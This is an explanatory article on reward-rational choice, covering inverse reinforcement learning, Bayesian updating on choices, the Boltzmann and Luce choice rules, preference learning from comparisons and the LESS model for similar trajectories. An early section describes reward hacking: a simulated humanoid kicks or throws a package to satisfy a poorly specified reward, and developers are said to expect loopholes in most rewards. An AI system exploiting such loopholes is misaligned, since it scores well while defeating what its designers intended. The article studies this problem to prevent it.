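# Reward-rational choice: inferring a reward function from the choices people make among options

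## Background: rewards, trajectories and choices as evidence

Reward-rational choice is a framework in machine learning and robotics for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. A learner (here always a computer program) treats an act such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two video clips or switching off a robot as a choice from a set of options. The learner assumes that people tend, though not reliably, to choose options that serve their aims, and it uses this assumption to infer the aim from the choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan named the framework and gave it a general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Most of its parts are much older and come from economics, psychology and control engineering.

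The learner represents the person's aim as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns higher numbers to courses of behaviour the person wants more. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, needs such a function because the program learns by trying different behaviours and shifting towards those that earn higher numbers. Traditionally, a programmer writes the function by hand.

### Why a hand-written reward often misses

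A reward function is easy to write for some tasks. In chess, the reward can simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) recall in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that programs that played against themselves for that reward surpassed the best human players. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples from housework, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The programmer has to express "clean" or "scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted.

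In *RDA* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to push a package smoothly to its destination. Under a human-designed reward, it kicked or threw the package there, presumably because the reward penalized rough handling too little. A reward written by a language model led to the same kind of behaviour. The automated designer that *RDA* introduces did produce a smooth push, so the failure is avoidable, but someone had to notice it first. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of similar anecdotes, reports that experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and advises distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. Such anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that competent people keep missing loopholes.

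Even a reward without loopholes can get the trade-offs wrong. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a good driver balances several aims at once but would struggle to write down exactly how much each one counts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats wrong trade-offs as a separate failure from loopholes and narrows down the weights with preference queries, so the designer is already learning from choices.

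Jeon and colleagues go further and treat the hand-written reward as one more piece of evidence about what its author intended. People's other actions are also evidence of what they want. Pushing a robot's arm away shows something about how the robot ought to move in general, and shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody in the house cares about tidiness.

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that inferring a reward has an advantage over copying behaviour: when the environment changes, the learner can use the reward to work out afresh what to do. Rawat and Rust describe an example with a simulated four-legged "ant". After training with a method that imitates demonstrations, the ant failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. With a reward inferred from demonstrations, it could develop a new crawling gait.

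### The basic terms, on a walk to the station

Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning, either through a park or along a road. A *state* is a description of her situation at one moment, such as the corner she has reached and whether the ground is wet. An *action* is what she does in a state, such as turning left. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in the whole walk. A *policy* is a rule, such as "park when dry, road when wet", that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The states, the actions and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another together form a *Markov decision process*.

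The park takes 10 minutes and is muddy today, while the road takes 13 minutes and is dry. One candidate reward function subtracts a point for every minute and ignores mud, which gives the park −10 and the road −13. Another also subtracts 6 points for muddy shoes, which gives the park −16 and the road −13. Because the two functions rank the walks differently, a learner can use her choice as evidence about which function is hers.

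A reward function usually scores each step, and the trajectory's reward is the sum. For long trajectories, many authors also apply *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Economists often write this factor as β, but the reward-learning literature uses β for the rationality coefficient, which measures how strongly choices follow reward. Discounting can be left out for short trajectories. Christiano and colleagues did so for clips of one to two seconds, which amounts to assuming that viewers don't care when in the clip something good happens.

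Now the inference. Before watching her, the learner gives each candidate a probability, the *prior*; say 50% each. It also needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function chooses. Suppose the model is that people take the better route four times out of five. She takes the road. The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it gives to what she did: 0.8 if she minds mud, 0.2 if she doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

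P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

The result is the *posterior*, which here gives "minds mud" a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If we treat mornings as independent, her taking the road on a second muddy morning raises this to 94%. If she then cuts through the park on the third morning, it drops back to 80%, since one odd choice shifts the probabilities without ruling out either hypothesis.

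### From shoppers to robots

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observable purchases instead of satisfaction, which nobody can measure directly. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A. To be consistent, she must then never buy B when she can afford A. Her choices reveal only how she ranks the baskets, so any numbers that give the same ranking represent her preferences equally well. The theory also makes no allowance for wavering, so a shopper who buys A on Monday and B on Tuesday breaks the consistency rule if she could have afforded either basket on both days.

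Psychologists had started from the fact that people's choices are inconsistent. Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that the impression an object makes varies from moment to moment, so that a person comparing two objects picks whichever impresses her more at the time. Her choices vary when the two are nearly equal and are almost always the same when they are far apart. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived a simpler rule for choice probabilities from an axiom about how options affect each other's chances of being chosen. In both theories inconsistency is useful, because how often someone picks A over B indicates how far apart the two are. Daniel McFadden introduced probabilistic choice to economics in 1973, and John Rust, who also co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended it in 1987 to decisions with later consequences. In their version the person always takes the best option, and her choices look inconsistent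 only because the observer can't see everything that matters to her.

Economists infer preferences mostly to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car ownership that estimated buyers' preferences under very high car taxes, then used those preferences to compute what would happen under other tax rates.

Engineers came to the same problem from control theory. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on recovering the objective behind optimal behaviour. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed it for artificial intelligence as the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Russell and Andrew Ng supplied methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement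 learning* (2000). They characterised the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. As a heuristic, they proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces the problem as ill-posed.

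Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can sometimes do as well as an expert without identifying her reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and mud. A learner that averages the same minutes and mud as the expert earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. This is enough to match her on the same streets, but it doesn't show what she would want if the streets changed.

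Ramachandran and Amir computed a posterior over reward functions instead of searching for a single one. They argued that a typical problem holds too little information to identify one reward function, and gave a four-state example in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same policy. In their choice model, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, which is the reward the expert could collect by taking it and acting optimally afterwards. They also assumed that the expert isn't exploring and follows a fixed policy. In tests with simulated demonstrators on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of the 2000 algorithm, even though the demonstrators were imperfect.

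*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced data from real people, tracking 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for twelve weeks and over 100,000 miles. Its model assigns probabilities to whole routes, with higher-reward routes exponentially more likely, and makes as few other assumptions as the data allow. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, this model gives each route a probability of one third, while a model that chooses turn by turn gives the route with a different first turn a half and the other two a quarter each.

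On 7,403 held-out trips, the route the model thought most likely covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, compared with 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model and 72.4% for a guess at the fastest route. The gain over the fastest-route guess is useful but modest. Rawat and Rust overstate the result by reporting it as nearly 80% of *paths*, since the model matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips. They also describe a later Google Maps model that scaled the approach to 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

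Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and it is hard to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Contractors watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds a pair. A neural network learned to give preferred clips a higher total reward. At the same time, a policy trained on the network's output and supplied new clips to compare. The researchers modelled people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip depends on the difference in total reward, much as the odds of winning a chess game depend on the difference in the players' ratings. They added a 10% chance of a random answer because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

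The method learned most of the tested tasks from feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and it learned a backflip from about an hour of human time. The learned reward had flaws, but fresh comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting them.

By 2020 researchers were also learning from physical corrections, spoken instructions, emergency stops and the state in which people leave a room, often with a separate model for each. Jeon and colleagues showed that one definition covers them all once the learner specifies what the person could have done instead and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. For example, pressing the off switch stands for halting on the spot, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow, so the press becomes a comparison between two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues had to modify some of the earlier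 methods to make them fit the definition.

### Questions to keep apart

Whether people choose as the model assumes is an empirical question. The woman on her way to the station might take the better route four times in five, walk out of habit, or be trying out routes because she has just moved in. The last possibility is a problem for much of this work, because her way of choosing may change as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several methods assume a person's policy stays fixed over time, even though they were built to handle uncertain or suboptimal people.

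Even if the model is exactly right, her choices may not determine the reward. Suppose there is a bakery on the road, and she doesn't mind mud but values the smell of bread at 6 points. The park then scores −10 and the road −7, the same gap of 3 points that mud aversion produces. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on every muddy morning, so a thousand such mornings would leave their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. Data from a different situation, such as a dry morning, would separate them, because only the mud-averse walker would go back to the park.

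If the learner's model of how a person chooses is wrong, it can become confident without evidence. Suppose the park gate is locked for a week and the learner doesn't know. She has to take the road, so her five walks along it carry no information about whether she minds mud. The learner still multiplies the odds by four each time and ends up 99.9% sure that she does. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating how reliably people choose does more harm than underestimating it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

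## The definition and the inference step by step

A robot has to cross a room and can go over a rug (A) or around it (B). Its owner picks B. Jeon and colleagues use one symbol for the options, one for what they mean for the robot's behaviour and one for the owner's reliability, and combine all three in one formula.

The *choice set*, C, contains the options. Here the options are A and B, and the owner sees both. When someone demonstrates a task, nobody lists the alternatives, so the learner takes C to be all the trajectories she could have demonstrated. Any option in C is written c, and the one she chose is c*.

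The reward function r assigns a number to each trajectory ξ, but an option may be something other than a trajectory, such as the sentence "Do not go over the water." The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories if the option is consistent with several. A and B are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. If the owner said "keep off the rug" instead, ψ could map her words to all the routes that avoid it, each equally likely, and the learner would use their average reward. We write r(ψ(c)) for the reward of option c's trajectory, or the expected reward if there are several.

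The probability that a person with reward function r chooses c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and Σ adds up the terms for all options c in C, including c*. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly reward drives the choice. At β = 0 every term equals 1 and all options are equally likely. Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a *reward-rational choice* if, with some choice set and grounding function, this formula can model it. They defend the exponential as the least committal rule for someone who settles for a good enough option.

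Adding the same amount to the reward of every option doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the extra factor cancels, so only differences in reward matter. Since β and r appear only as a product, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

### Updating on one choice

Suppose the learner is considering two reward functions that the owner might have. Under r1 (protect the rug), A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 2. Under r2 (be quick), A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1. Before seeing a choice, the learner considers r1 and r2 equally likely.

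With β = 1, an owner with r1 picks B with probability exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. An owner with r2 picks it with probability exp(1) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 2.72 / 10.11, or 0.27. In these symbols, Bayes' rule reads:

P(r | c*) = P(c* | r, C) · P(r) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidate reward functions. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior on r1 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77.

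| | Reward of A | Reward of B | P(B) at β = 0 | P(B) at β = 1 | P(B) at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1, protect the rug | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| r2, be quick | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Posterior on r1 after B | | | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The owner does the same thing in each of the last three columns. Only the learner's assumption about how reliable she is changes, and this moves the posterior from 0.50 to 0.95, so a later section covers how to set β.

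If she had picked A, with β = 1, the learner would have given r2 a probability of 0.86, so A would have been stronger evidence for speed than B is for the rug. Someone who wants to protect the rug loses two points by sending the robot across it, while someone in a hurry loses only one by sending it round, so B is more likely to be chosen by mistake.

### When choices become constraints

To see what happens for very reliable people, divide the top and bottom of the choice formula by exp(β · r(ψ(c*))):

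P(c* | r, C) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β · [r(ψ(c)) − r(ψ(c*))]))

The sum now runs over the other options only. If any of them has a higher reward than c*, its term grows without limit as β → ∞, and the probability of choosing c* falls to zero. If all of them have lower rewards, their terms vanish and the probability rises to one. In the limit, then, a choice eliminates every reward function under which another option would have been better. Those that remain satisfy

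r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for all c in C

The owner's choice of B eliminates r2, under which B earns 1 and A earns 2.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, we can picture the constraint geometrically. Suppose A scores 0 for sparing the rug and 2 for speed, and B scores 1 for each. Let u be the weight on sparing the rug and v the weight on speed. Then r1 has u = 2 and v = 0, and r2 has u = 0 and v = 1. Choosing B requires u + v ≥ 2v, or u ≥ v. If we plot each pair of weights as a point on a plane, the line u = v passes through the origin and cuts the plane in half, and the choice of B rules out the half where speed has the larger weight.

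Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write the general case as

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, Φ(ξ) lists a trajectory's total (discounted) feature scores, ξ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and ξ⁻ is the rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With three features the boundary is a plane instead of a line, and with more it is a hyperplane. After several choices, the remaining weights lie where all the permitted halves overlap, which is a cone with its tip at zero. Multiplying any weights in the cone by ten gives weights that are also in the cone, so the constraints can at best determine how the features trade off against each other.

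A comparison supplies one such inequality, while a demonstration supplies one for each alternative trajectory and so usually narrows the region more. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world whose three features are going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching a goal. A comparison between two routes rules out reward functions that favour going on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both routes end there. A demonstration also rules out reward functions that make the goal bad, because some of the routes the person could have shown don't reach it.

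The constraint version is easy to work with but doesn't allow for mistaken choices. Suppose furniture later blocks the way round, leaving a detour so long that it scores 1 for sparing the rug and 0 for speed. The owner now sends the robot across the rug, which requires 2v ≥ u. Together with u ≥ v, this leaves a thin wedge of weights that contains neither r1 nor r2. The probabilistic version with β = 1 keeps both candidates and lowers the probability of r1 from 0.77 to 0.31. The owner may have slipped once, or she may care about both things, with weights such as 3 for the rug and 2 for speed, which explain both choices. A learner that started with only r1 and r2 can't infer such weights by either method, since Bayes' rule only moves probability among the candidates it starts with.

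Constraints also discard some information that the probabilities keep. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every constraint, a degeneracy that Ng and Russell encountered in 2000. The choice formula gives B a probability of 0.5 under that reward and 0.88 under r1, so repeated choices of B make the zero reward less likely relative to r1.

### Why the exact update is usually out of reach

The rug example requires computing only four exponentials. A robot that picks one of four moves at each of 20 steps has over a trillion possible trajectories, and the sum in the choice formula has a term for each. For an arm that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral over all possible motions. Z is another integral, over all possible reward functions. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call the problem "doubly intractable" for this reason.

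A learner comparing two candidate reward functions can drop Z, because Z is the same for both, but not the sum over options, because that sum depends on the reward function. Hoegerman and Losey illustrate this with a robot learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. The "horizontal" reward gives a horizontal cup −5, the best score available under that reward. The "vertical" reward gives the same cup about −1.6, the worst score available under that one. If the learner compares only the numerators, it takes the horizontal cup as evidence for "vertical", because −1.6 is larger than −5. With a high β, it then always concludes "vertical", whatever the person shows it. Including the sum over options corrects this by comparing each score with the others available under the same reward.

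One remedy is to draw some trajectories at random and use their average in place of the full sum. Another is to find the best trajectory under each candidate and use only its term. In the cup example, Hoegerman and Losey found sampling more accurate for low β and the single best trajectory more accurate for high β. This makes sense because at high β the best trajectory dominates the sum, and a small random sample will probably miss it. They also adapted a statistical method that generates an artificial trajectory for each candidate it tests, in a way that makes the sums cancel. With 100 simulated people on each of three robot tasks, this method estimated the reward weights more accurately than the other approximations, and ignoring the sum did worst. On the cup problem, the adapted method took about 20% longer than sampling or using the single best trajectory.

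The integral over reward functions requires different methods. A grid works when there are only a few weights. In a study of a robot arm with three features, Jeon and colleagues evaluated 1,371 points covering the possible weights. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of weights, so grids soon become impractical. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends more time where the posterior is higher. With demonstrations, this takes a lot of computation. The model scores each action by its value under optimal behaviour afterwards (its *optimal value*), so the method has to solve a planning problem for each new reward function it visits.

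Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead infer the optimal values first, then compute the reward as the value of an action minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. They approximate the posterior by *variational inference*, choosing a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusting its parameters to fit. Theirs is the first Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning to train from raw pixels.

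In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) apply variational inference to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Their neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. They remark that the reward-rational framework gives these signals a common interpretation but doesn't by itself provide a method that scales, which seems fair. Approximations can also lose the uncertainty they were meant to capture. An earlier variational method tied the reward to a single estimate of the optimal values, and Bajgar and colleagues argue that it therefore greatly underestimates uncertainty.

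Many learners skip the posterior and look for the one reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, the *maximum-likelihood* estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as ordinary supervised learning. For each comparison, the learner computes a penalty,

log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

and adjusts the reward function to make the total penalty small. The reward can be a weighted sum of known features, or a neural network if nobody knows the right features in advance. For language models, the usual recipe in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a small network on top of a pretrained model and fits it in this way to people's choices between two answers. There is no integral over rewards, and with two options the sum in the choice formula has two terms.

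The penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between winner and loser widens. If all the comparisons agree, an unrestricted fit will therefore scale up the rewards without limit, so developers commonly add a term that penalizes large weights. A single best estimate also omits how sure the learner should be. With β = 1 and only the two rug candidates, maximum likelihood picks r1 after one choice of B, and the result doesn't show that r2 still had a 23% chance. With the full posterior, a robot could avoid routes that are bad under either candidate, or ask the owner again before crossing something valuable.

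### The assumptions in the formula

Better computation brings the learner closer to the exact posterior, but that posterior can still be wrong if the choice model is wrong. The model assumes that the person has one fixed reward function, that the learner knows her options, that the grounding is correct, that her errors depend only on reward, and that her choices are independent given her reward function.

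People's answers change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison was hard. This fits the choice formula, which predicts more reversals between close options. But models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which looks more like drift than noise around a fixed reward. Some people, for instance, came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. If preferences change, the learner also needs a way to choose which ones to serve, a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024)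 raises for methods that assume a single static reward.

Assigning each trajectory a single number is a strong assumption even at one moment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people may hold values they can't weigh on a common scale. The formula can only represent such a person as roughly indifferent. That could mislead a robot, because someone who is indifferent between two options would choose either one if it were slightly improved, while someone who can't compare them might not.

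The learner often has to guess the options, especially when they are implicit. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways of getting them wrong and finds that some do no harm on average, while others change the inferred reward. The learner can also get the grounding wrong. A person comparing two clips might judge how good the decisions were, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes. She would then consider buying a lottery ticket a poor choice even in the clip where it wins, and a learner that grounds her answer in total reward would misread it.

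In the formula, the probability of an error depends only on the reward gap and β. It leaves out tiredness, question order and question wording, all of which the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as influences on people's answers. In the kidney study, slower respondents and those who weighed more features gave less stable answers, even after Keswani and colleagues allowed for how close each comparison was. Christiano and colleagues departed from the formula by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, so the probability of an error doesn't approach zero as the gap grows. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes setting β separately for each comparison, according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. Both approaches still treat errors as something to discount, even where people consistently lean towards the wrong option.

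The learner can multiply the likelihoods of successive choices because it assumes the choices are independent. Suppose the owner decides once that the robot should go round the rug and then gives the same answer five times without thinking about it again. Multiplying the likelihoods treats this as five decisions, and at β = 1 it raises the probability of r1 to 99.7%, when the one decision supports only 77%. Independence is especially doubtful for corrections to a moving robot, because people often use one push to fix what went wrong with the last. Hoegerman and Losey had ten people correct a robot arm on three tasks, and estimated the reward weights more accurately when they modelled each person's corrections as a connected series. Jeon and colleagues point out that independence also fails when several kinds of feedback are available at once, because switching a robot off means something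 different if the person could have corrected it instead.

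## The choice rule: where the exponential form comes from and how it handles similar options

Researchers have justified the exponential in the choice formula with an axiom about odds, with random errors in how people value options, and with the principle of maximum entropy. These justifications make different assumptions about the person, but they all lead to wrong predictions when some options are nearly identical.

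### Luce's axiom

Suppose a robot's owner sends it around the rug three times as often as over the rug. Under Luce's axiom, this ratio stays the same however many other routes become available. New routes can take probability away from the first two, but only by the same proportion from each. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA.

If every option has some chance, the axiom leads to a simple rule. Pick one option as a yardstick and give it a value of 1. Give any other option x a value v(x) equal to the odds of choosing x over the yardstick. The axiom makes these odds the same in every choice set, so v(x) is a fixed number, and within any set the probabilities are proportional to the values:

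P(x | C) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

If we assign the route over the rug a value of 1, the way round has a value of 3, and the owner picks the way round with probability 3/4. Adding a third route with a value of 1 lowers that probability to 3/5, but the owner is still three times as likely to pick the way round as the route over the rug.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, prove a related result for sufficiently varied options. Luce's rule is the only one under which a person who is more likely to choose A than B against one set of rivals is also more likely to choose A against every other set. Choice probabilities can therefore reveal a ranking that never depends on the rivals only if they follow Luce's rule.

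The choice rule becomes exponential when we set v(x) = exp(β · r(x)). Any positive v(x) can be written this way, so this step adds no assumption if reward is only a summary of someone's choices. It does add one if the reward has a structure of its own. For example, if a route loses one point for every minute it takes, an extra minute must cut the odds of choosing it over another route by the same factor whether it takes two minutes or sixty. People might well care more about the difference between two and three minutes than between sixty and sixty-one. A rule with v(x) equal to 1 divided by the number of minutes would allow for that, and it also satisfies Luce's axiom.

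### Random errors in valuation

Economists usually derive the rule differently, by assuming that the person adds a random error to each option's reward and takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, but with three or more options these give no convenient formula for the choice probabilities, as McFadden explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976).

The *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, does give one. The probability that a Gumbel error is below y is exp(−e^(−y)). With β = 1, option x's total is therefore below t with probability exp(−e^(r(x) − t)). Let S be the sum of exp(r(y)) over all the options. The probability density for x's total to land at t while all the other totals stay below t is

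exp(r(x)) · e^(−t) · exp(−S · e^(−t))

and adding this up over all values of t gives exp(r(x)) / S, which is the choice formula. For any other β, divide the errors by β.

Gul and colleagues credit this construction to Holman and Marley, and also to McFadden. McFadden also showed that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel errors produce Luce's rule.

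On this account β measures how small the errors are, so it stays constant as long as their spread does. These "errors" need not be mistakes because, as McFadden points out, the same mathematics describes both one person whose valuations waver and a population whose members have settled but different tastes. A learner that pools many people's choices can't tell from the formula which case applies.

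The assumption of independent errors is hard to defend for trajectories. If the owner thinks the passage behind the sofa is wider than it is, she will overrate every route that goes through it.

### Maximum entropy and settling for good enough

Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's reward falls short of the best she could have got by ε on average. They want to assume nothing else about her, so among the patterns of choice with this average shortfall, they select the one with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the shortfall allows. Maximising −Σ p · log p with the average reward held fixed makes log p equal to a constant plus β · r, which is the exponential rule again. β is set so that the average shortfall is ε. It goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, and it reaches zero when ε equals the shortfall of someone who chooses at random.

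They present this person as the economist Herbert Simon's *satisficer*, who looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. They conclude from the derivation that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are "in fact equivalent". This claims too much, because Simon's satisficer takes any option above a threshold, while the derivation fixes how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average.

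Suppose three routes have rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and anything above 7 is good enough. If the satisficer takes the first acceptable route that comes to mind, and each is equally likely to come first, she picks the 10 and the 8 half the time each and never picks the 0. Her average reward is 9, which is 1 short of the best, so ε is 1. The exponential rule with the same shortfall has a β of about 0.30 and gives the three routes probabilities of 63%, 34% and 3%. It therefore predicts a preference between the two good routes that she doesn't have, and it predicts that she will occasionally take the worst route, which she never does. A learner that used the rule to interpret her choices would infer that the 10 and the 8 were equally good, because she picks them equally often. Applying maximum entropy to Simon's condition that an option be good enough would give all the acceptable options equal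 probability, which is not an exponential rule.

Another problem with the derivation is that the β implied by a given ε depends on the options and their rewards. In each row below, the person's average reward is 0.5 less than the best option's.

| Rewards of the options | Probability of choosing the best | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 10 and 0 | 95% | 0.29 |
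| 2, and three options at 0 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2, and a hundred options at 0 | 75% | 2.85 |

If two options differ in reward by less than 0.5, no β produces a shortfall of ε, since even someone who always took the worse one would lose less than that. If there are a hundred more bad options and the learner keeps β at 0.55, the probability of choosing the best one drops from 75% to 3%, and the shortfall rises to 1.94.

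This matters for inference because a learner compares candidate reward functions that assign different rewards to the same options. In the rug example, the two routes differ by 2 points under r1 (protect the rug) and by 1 point under r2 (be quick). If ε were fixed at 0.5, β would be 0.55 for r1 and 0 for r2, and seeing the owner choose the way round would raise the probability of r1 from 50% to 60%. If β were fixed at 0.55 for both, the same choice would raise it to 67%.

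Maximum entropy therefore supports an exponential rule for one reward function and one choice set at a time, but it does not support using the same β across all of them, as learners normally do. β would be constant if people traded average reward against entropy at a fixed rate, or if their valuation errors always had the same spread. Either could be true, but it would have to be established from data about people.

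### The duplicates problem

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example involved a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. If someone is torn between the Debussy and one Beethoven recording, adding the other recording shouldn't make them much less likely to choose the Debussy.

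The same thing happens with routes. Suppose there is one good route on the left of an obstacle and an equally good one on the right. The choice formula gives each a probability of 50%. If two near-copies of the right route are added, the formula gives each of the four routes 25%, so the predicted chance of going left halves even though the left route hasn't changed.

Each derivation leads to this mistake for a different reason. Luce's axiom fixes the ratio between the left route and the original right route, so any probability the copies receive must come from both. With independent errors, the right side gets three chances of a favorable error, while the left gets one. Maximum entropy spreads probability over options and counts each copy as another option.

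Replacing the exponential with another curve doesn't fix the rule's handling of similar options. McFadden's example is a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People choose the pony over either bicycle half the time. When all three are available, they still choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. If the rule uses a single number for each option and doesn't account for similarity, the even splits in the pairs mean that the three numbers must be equal, so under the rule each option must be chosen a third of the time.

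One fix is to let the errors depend on each other. If people differ in how much they like animals and machines, someone who overrates the first bicycle probably overrates the second too, so the two bicycles compete mainly with each other. McFadden thought this kind of model had the greatest potential, but in 1976 the computation was impractical for more than four options.

The *attribute rule* of Gul and colleagues fixes the problem differently. The person first chooses an attribute by Luce's rule, then an option that has it. Suppose someone picks a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care what colour the bus is. If there are three buses, the rule splits the 60% equally among them, so each bus gets 20% and the train keeps its 40%. Luce's rule can't reproduce this pattern, because each bus is chosen more often than the train when they are the only two options but less often when all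 four are available.

The attribute rule also handles options that partly overlap. Suppose a traveller likes two destinations equally and doesn't mind which airline she flies with. One airline serves both destinations, and two smaller airlines serve one each. She chooses the larger airline three quarters of the time when only one of the smaller ones is available. Luce's rule then predicts that she will choose it 60% of the time when all three are available. The attribute rule predicts half, because she first picks a destination and then chooses evenly between the two airlines that serve it.

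However, someone has to decide which options share an attribute. Gul and colleagues stress that this depends on the person and can't be determined from the objects alone. For example, a passenger who only travels in red vehicles wouldn't treat a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates.

### LESS: dividing by the crowd

The attribute rule works with categories, but robot trajectories vary continuously. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that this makes the duplicates problem normal in robotics. Every trajectory has slight variations, and some have many more than others. A path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has far fewer than a path through open space.

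Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), starts from the attribute rule, with a trajectory's list of feature scores as its only attribute. Trajectories with identical scores then count as one option. To handle trajectories that are merely similar, LESS replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a similarity s that fades with the distance between the feature scores:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

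The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and becomes an integral when they form a continuum. It measures how crowded the neighbourhood of ξ is. In the example with four routes, if we treat the copies as exact, the left route has a crowding of 1 and each right route has a crowding of 3. Their weights are then 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the left route keeps its 50%.

The result depends on how quickly similarity fades as feature scores grow further apart. If it fades almost at once, every trajectory with its own feature scores counts as unique, and if it barely fades, all trajectories are equally crowded. In both cases the crowding terms cancel and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues set the rate automatically by fitting a smooth density to a sample of trajectories.

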